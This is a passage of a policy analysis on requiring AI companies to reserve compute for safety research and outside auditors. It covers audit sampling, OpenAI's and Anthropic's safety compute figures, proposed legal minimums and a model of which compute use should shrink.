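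Random sampling would greatly reduce the exposure. Suppose the small firm's 20,000 GPU-hours consist of 1,250 jobs, each using eight GPUs for two hours, and the firm secretly uses a fifth of the jobs for its own product. An independent reviewer who inspects ten jobs at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one improper job. Inspecting twenty, less than 2% of the total, raises the chance to nearly 99%. If only one job in fifty were improper, ten inspections would find one just 18% of the time, and the reviewer would need to inspect about 114 jobs for a 90% chance. A provider could reasonably ignore misuse on that scale.

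The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises an improper job, and that the firm can't predict or alter the sample. The provider would have to keep copies of the code and data from all the jobs until the reviewer had chosen which to check, which would create a new store of sensitive files. To protect the files from the provider's staff, they could be encrypted with a key that only the auditor holds. The auditor would then unlock only the chosen jobs, and could lose the rest of the award for refusing to do so.

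If the audit ends in a public report, the provider can check the project's compute use more easily. It can estimate the compute needed from the number of tests, the length of the answers and the size of the model, then compare the estimate with the hours used. The provider has to accept usage well above the estimate, because this rule of thumb greatly underestimates the compute needed to generate text.

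## Should AI companies have to set compute aside for safety?

A pooled fund for audits would depend on contributions from AI companies. A broader proposal is that each company should use a fixed share of its compute for safety work. Most versions let the company do all of that work itself, so even a large share might give outside researchers and auditors no compute.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company gave itself four years to solve the problem and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

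The words "to date" limited OpenAI's promise to a fixed amount of compute. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the team had 20% of OpenAI's compute, an amount that would have grown as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's total had doubled every six months, the promised amount would have been 5% of it after one year and less than 0.1% after four years.

Fortune (2024) reported in May that the team never received this compute, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI had not published its total compute, so outsiders could not measure the shortfall.

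Outside researchers would have gained little computing time even if OpenAI had kept its promise to set compute aside for safety, because the compute was for the company's own team. The announcement invited researchers to join that team.

### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measurement of how much of its compute goes to safety. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the division of compute as one of three things the public should be able to track. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development during one week in July went to safety work. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a range of 6 to 12%, but the two figures are shares of different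 totals.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls its figures conservative. But one week is a small sample, and a company that chooses which week to publish can choose a favorable one. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that the 6% also rests on "best-effort" labels. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor such figures, which would make them more credible.

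Safety work's share of Anthropic's total compute is smaller, because the 6% leaves out the chips that serve customers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, found in Anthropic's accounts that paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. If research took the other 73%, safety work took about 4% of the total. Neither the 6% nor the 4% shows how much compute, if any, Anthropic gave to outsiders.

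### Minimum shares set by law

*How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by AI Futures Project, is the most detailed proposal for a legal minimum. The group, which forecasts AI development, suggests that the US government require leading AI companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave 5% for making models more capable.

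The safety minimum would start much lower, at about 5%. The AI Futures Project chose that level because little harm would result even if companies used all of that compute for capability research. The government would adjust the rules until they produced useful safety work, then raise the minimum. The group wants the stricter limits in force once AI can fully automate software engineering, and recommends testing a minimum of 5% to 20% before then.

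Companies would normally have to publish the results and code from their safety compute. They could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety non-profits, which would exclude commercial audit firms. This version is the only one here that expressly provides for outsiders, but a company could still keep every GPU-hour for its own staff.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, prefers a conditional rule. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move resources into safety research or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. Outsiders would gain compute only if the incentives also rewarded companies for giving it away.

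Gan reports that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A company could meet this target by hiring people without giving them much compute. Gan also reports that the White House accord of September 2026 sets no compute share for safety.

### Which use should shrink

If a company's total compute is fixed, any extra compute for safety must come from another use. Gan built a mathematical model to compare taking it from serving customers with taking it from capability research, which makes models more powerful.

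At the start, the company in the model uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Over 18 months, its AI advances from being able to fully automate software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. Its total compute doubles every six months. More capable AI brings a greater risk that people permanently lose control of it, but knowledge from safety research lowers all later risk.

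A regulator wants to reduce that risk without harming customers too much. Taking the compute from customers gives them less service now but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research does delay them, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each one but also means the company spends longer with each dangerous model. Under Gan's main assumptions, the extra preparation matters more, and compute taken from capability research reduces risk by 25% more than the same amount taken from customers.

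Slower research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for chips, since the company can use its research chips to serve customers once capability research ends, if there is enough demand and the chips suit the work. The more of these chips customers can use, the more a delay hurts them.

Gan assumes that the value of the service rises with the square root of the compute, so four times as much compute is worth twice as much. Suppose customers have already given up enough to raise the safety share to 14.8%, which leaves them with 35.2%. If their share can rise to 95% when capability research ends, the value of their service rises by 64%:

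√(0.95 ÷ 0.352) − 1 = 0.64

If they can use no more than their original 45%, it rises by only 13%. The table shows, in the model's own units, how much each source reduces risk per unit of service customers lose.

| Share customers can use after research ends | Rise in value of service | Risk reduction if customers give up compute | Risk reduction if research gives it up | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
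| 95% | 64% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 63.5% | 34% | 0.084 | 0.084 | Equal |
| 45% | 13% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

The threshold is therefore 63.5%. Above it, extra safety compute should come from customers. Below it, some should come from capability research.

The model does not distinguish between safety work inside and outside the company, so a regulator could follow Gan's advice exactly without giving outside researchers any GPU time.

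### What the model's numbers mean

Gan's probabilities of catastrophe are either assumed or calculated from assumptions, so they aren't estimates of the real danger. Gan starts with a 75% probability if the company makes no changes, a number the AI Futures Project used in an illustration "for the sake of example". Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the probability to 40%, which is also from that illustration.

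From that starting point, taking a constant 14.8% share of compute from customers for safety lowers the probability of catastrophe to 58%. Spending most of the safety compute early lowers it to 51%, with the same loss to customers. If the starting probability is 25%, early spending lowers it to 14%. The threshold is 63.5% for both starting probabilities, so the choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from research does not depend on how likely catastrophe is.

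The threshold depends on other assumptions. If capability research starts with 65% of the compute instead of 50%, the threshold rises to 97%, and taking compute from research loses less value even if customers can use everything it frees. If the value of the service rises more nearly in proportion to compute (as compute to the three-quarter power), the threshold falls to 43%, and taking compute from customers loses less value in both of Gan's main cases. The threshold also rises if the regulator is willing to take more from customers, because each further cut hurts them more.

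Gan applies the model to Anthropic, where at least 73% of compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. In the model, once research exceeds 64% of spending, it is the cheaper source of compute for safety work, however much compute customers can use. Gan concludes that Anthropic should get the compute for extra safety work by slowing capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share may be below 64%. Gan reports that OpenAI spent about half its compute budget on research in 2025, which would leave open whether research is the cheaper source there.

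The finding about timing has a clearer practical use. The best simple plan Gan tested gives safety 26% of compute until the company is 30% of the way to the most capable AI, then 5%. It gives safety more compute early because early knowledge reduces risk for longer and customers lose less while the company's compute is still small. The AI Futures Project's minimum would start low and rise, but the two plans are compatible if the government finishes its trials before the dangerous period begins.

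They differ more over when to slow capability research. Gan's plans mostly cut it early, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable near the end, when more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan's main version assumes safety research is equally productive throughout. If its productivity rose fast enough, more of the safety compute should also come late.

### Telling safety work from capability work

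If companies must spend a minimum share of their compute on safety, someone has to decide what counts as safety work. Suppose a company trains a model to find errors in the code it writes. The training makes the model easier to supervise, but also a better programmer that can speed up the next round of research. The company could honestly count the project as either safety work or capability work.

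CAIS avoids the problem on its cluster by approving each project in advance, which is feasible with dozens of projects. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint, and nobody could review every job they ran. The company also plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to its registration statement, which Gan quotes.

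The AI Futures Project proposes checking whether a company has published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would pay the full cost and have to share the results with its competitors. Publication would also help outsiders who receive no compute, because they could read the code and build on the results.

But a company that must publish its code will avoid using its most valuable methods in safety experiments, so researchers may learn less about its actual products. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for more exceptions. Each exception gives the company another chance to hide capability research, so auditors would need to see the full records.

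### Gaming the labels

Suppose a company spends 50% of its compute on capability research and 5% on safety. If it relabels a fifth of the capability research as safety, it can report 15% for safety without changing any experiments. It could also fill its quota with long, simple runs that nobody needs.

Publishing the work would expose crude cheating, because competitors and outside researchers could see if it was useless or unrelated to safety. Auditors could check the published work against the company's job records, and the AI Futures Project also proposes staff interviews and whistleblower protections. None of this would reliably catch a company that chose real but unimportant safety projects.

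The minimum for customers has loopholes too. A company could sell compute to a partner, have the partner use it to generate training data, and then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying such data or training on their customers' data.

Even if companies label their compute use honestly, a set-aside rule may be hard to get right when safety work also speeds up capability research. Gan tests this case, assuming that the regulator can see exactly how the company uses its compute. With the same limit on customers' losses, a fixed rule can leave the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than a rule chosen with full knowledge. When safety work doesn't speed up capability research, the difference is at most 0.15 points. These results come from the same invented scenario, but they suggest that a regulator should measure what safety projects contribute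 to capability as well as how much compute they use.

### Quality and the number of chips

A company can meet any required percentage of compute with poor safety research. Business Today reports that Anthropic itself calls compute an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some of the work depends more on human expertise.

More compute for safety also brings diminishing returns. In Gan's model, doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half rises with the square root of the share. Gan chose these proportions, and nobody has measured them.

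The AI Futures Project agrees that compute is a poor substitute for what matters, and would eventually prefer a limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would cap it, for example at a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. That would reward good safety work directly. But assessors can disagree widely about the risk, companies would press them for lower estimates, and bias would be hard to prove. An auditor can count GPU-hours with much less room for argument, which is a good reason to start with compute.

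A minimum share also addresses a shortage of compute, which good researchers cannot fix themselves. If Fortune's sources were right, the Superalignment team had skilled leaders and a clear task but did not get the chips it was promised.

### Rivals who don't follow

A company that moves compute into safety may fall behind one that doesn't. Because a legal minimum applies to all American companies, it removes this risk among them, but not between countries. The full proposal from the AI Futures Project would slow research considerably. By Gan's formula, cutting the research share from 50% to 5% would reduce the pace of research to about a third of what it was.

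The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in AI by roughly four to eight months, and that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American ones stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. The United States could speed up again if its lead became too small. The group argues that American companies' security is too weak to keep their best models from being stolen, so faster progress would help China as well. These are the group's own judgements. A government that waited too long to speed up might be unable to recover the lead.

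Gan's model allows a delay of up to 12 months, but it does not simulate how a rival would respond. If the company takes the compute from customer use, new capabilities still arrive on time, so it loses sales but not its technical lead. The objection is therefore much stronger against the full proposal than against a 5% minimum, which is close to what Anthropic already spends.

### How much outsiders could get

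Even a small part of a 5% minimum would be a lot of compute for outsiders. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gan. Five percent of that is $278 million. A tenth of the 5%, about $28 million a quarter, would let outsiders rent 7 million H100-hours at Lambda's October price. That is more than half of what Isambard-AI can supply in a quarter and about 25 times what the CAIS cluster can.

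A company with too little publishable safety work to meet its minimum might donate compute willingly. It would have less reason to donate if its own researchers were short of chips, and it could avoid non-profits that had criticised it. To guarantee outsiders a share, the law would have to set a separate minimum for them and let an independent body choose the recipients, as a pooled audit fund would. The law should also let recipients take the value as money when they need staff, API access or another provider's machines more than the company's GPU-hours.
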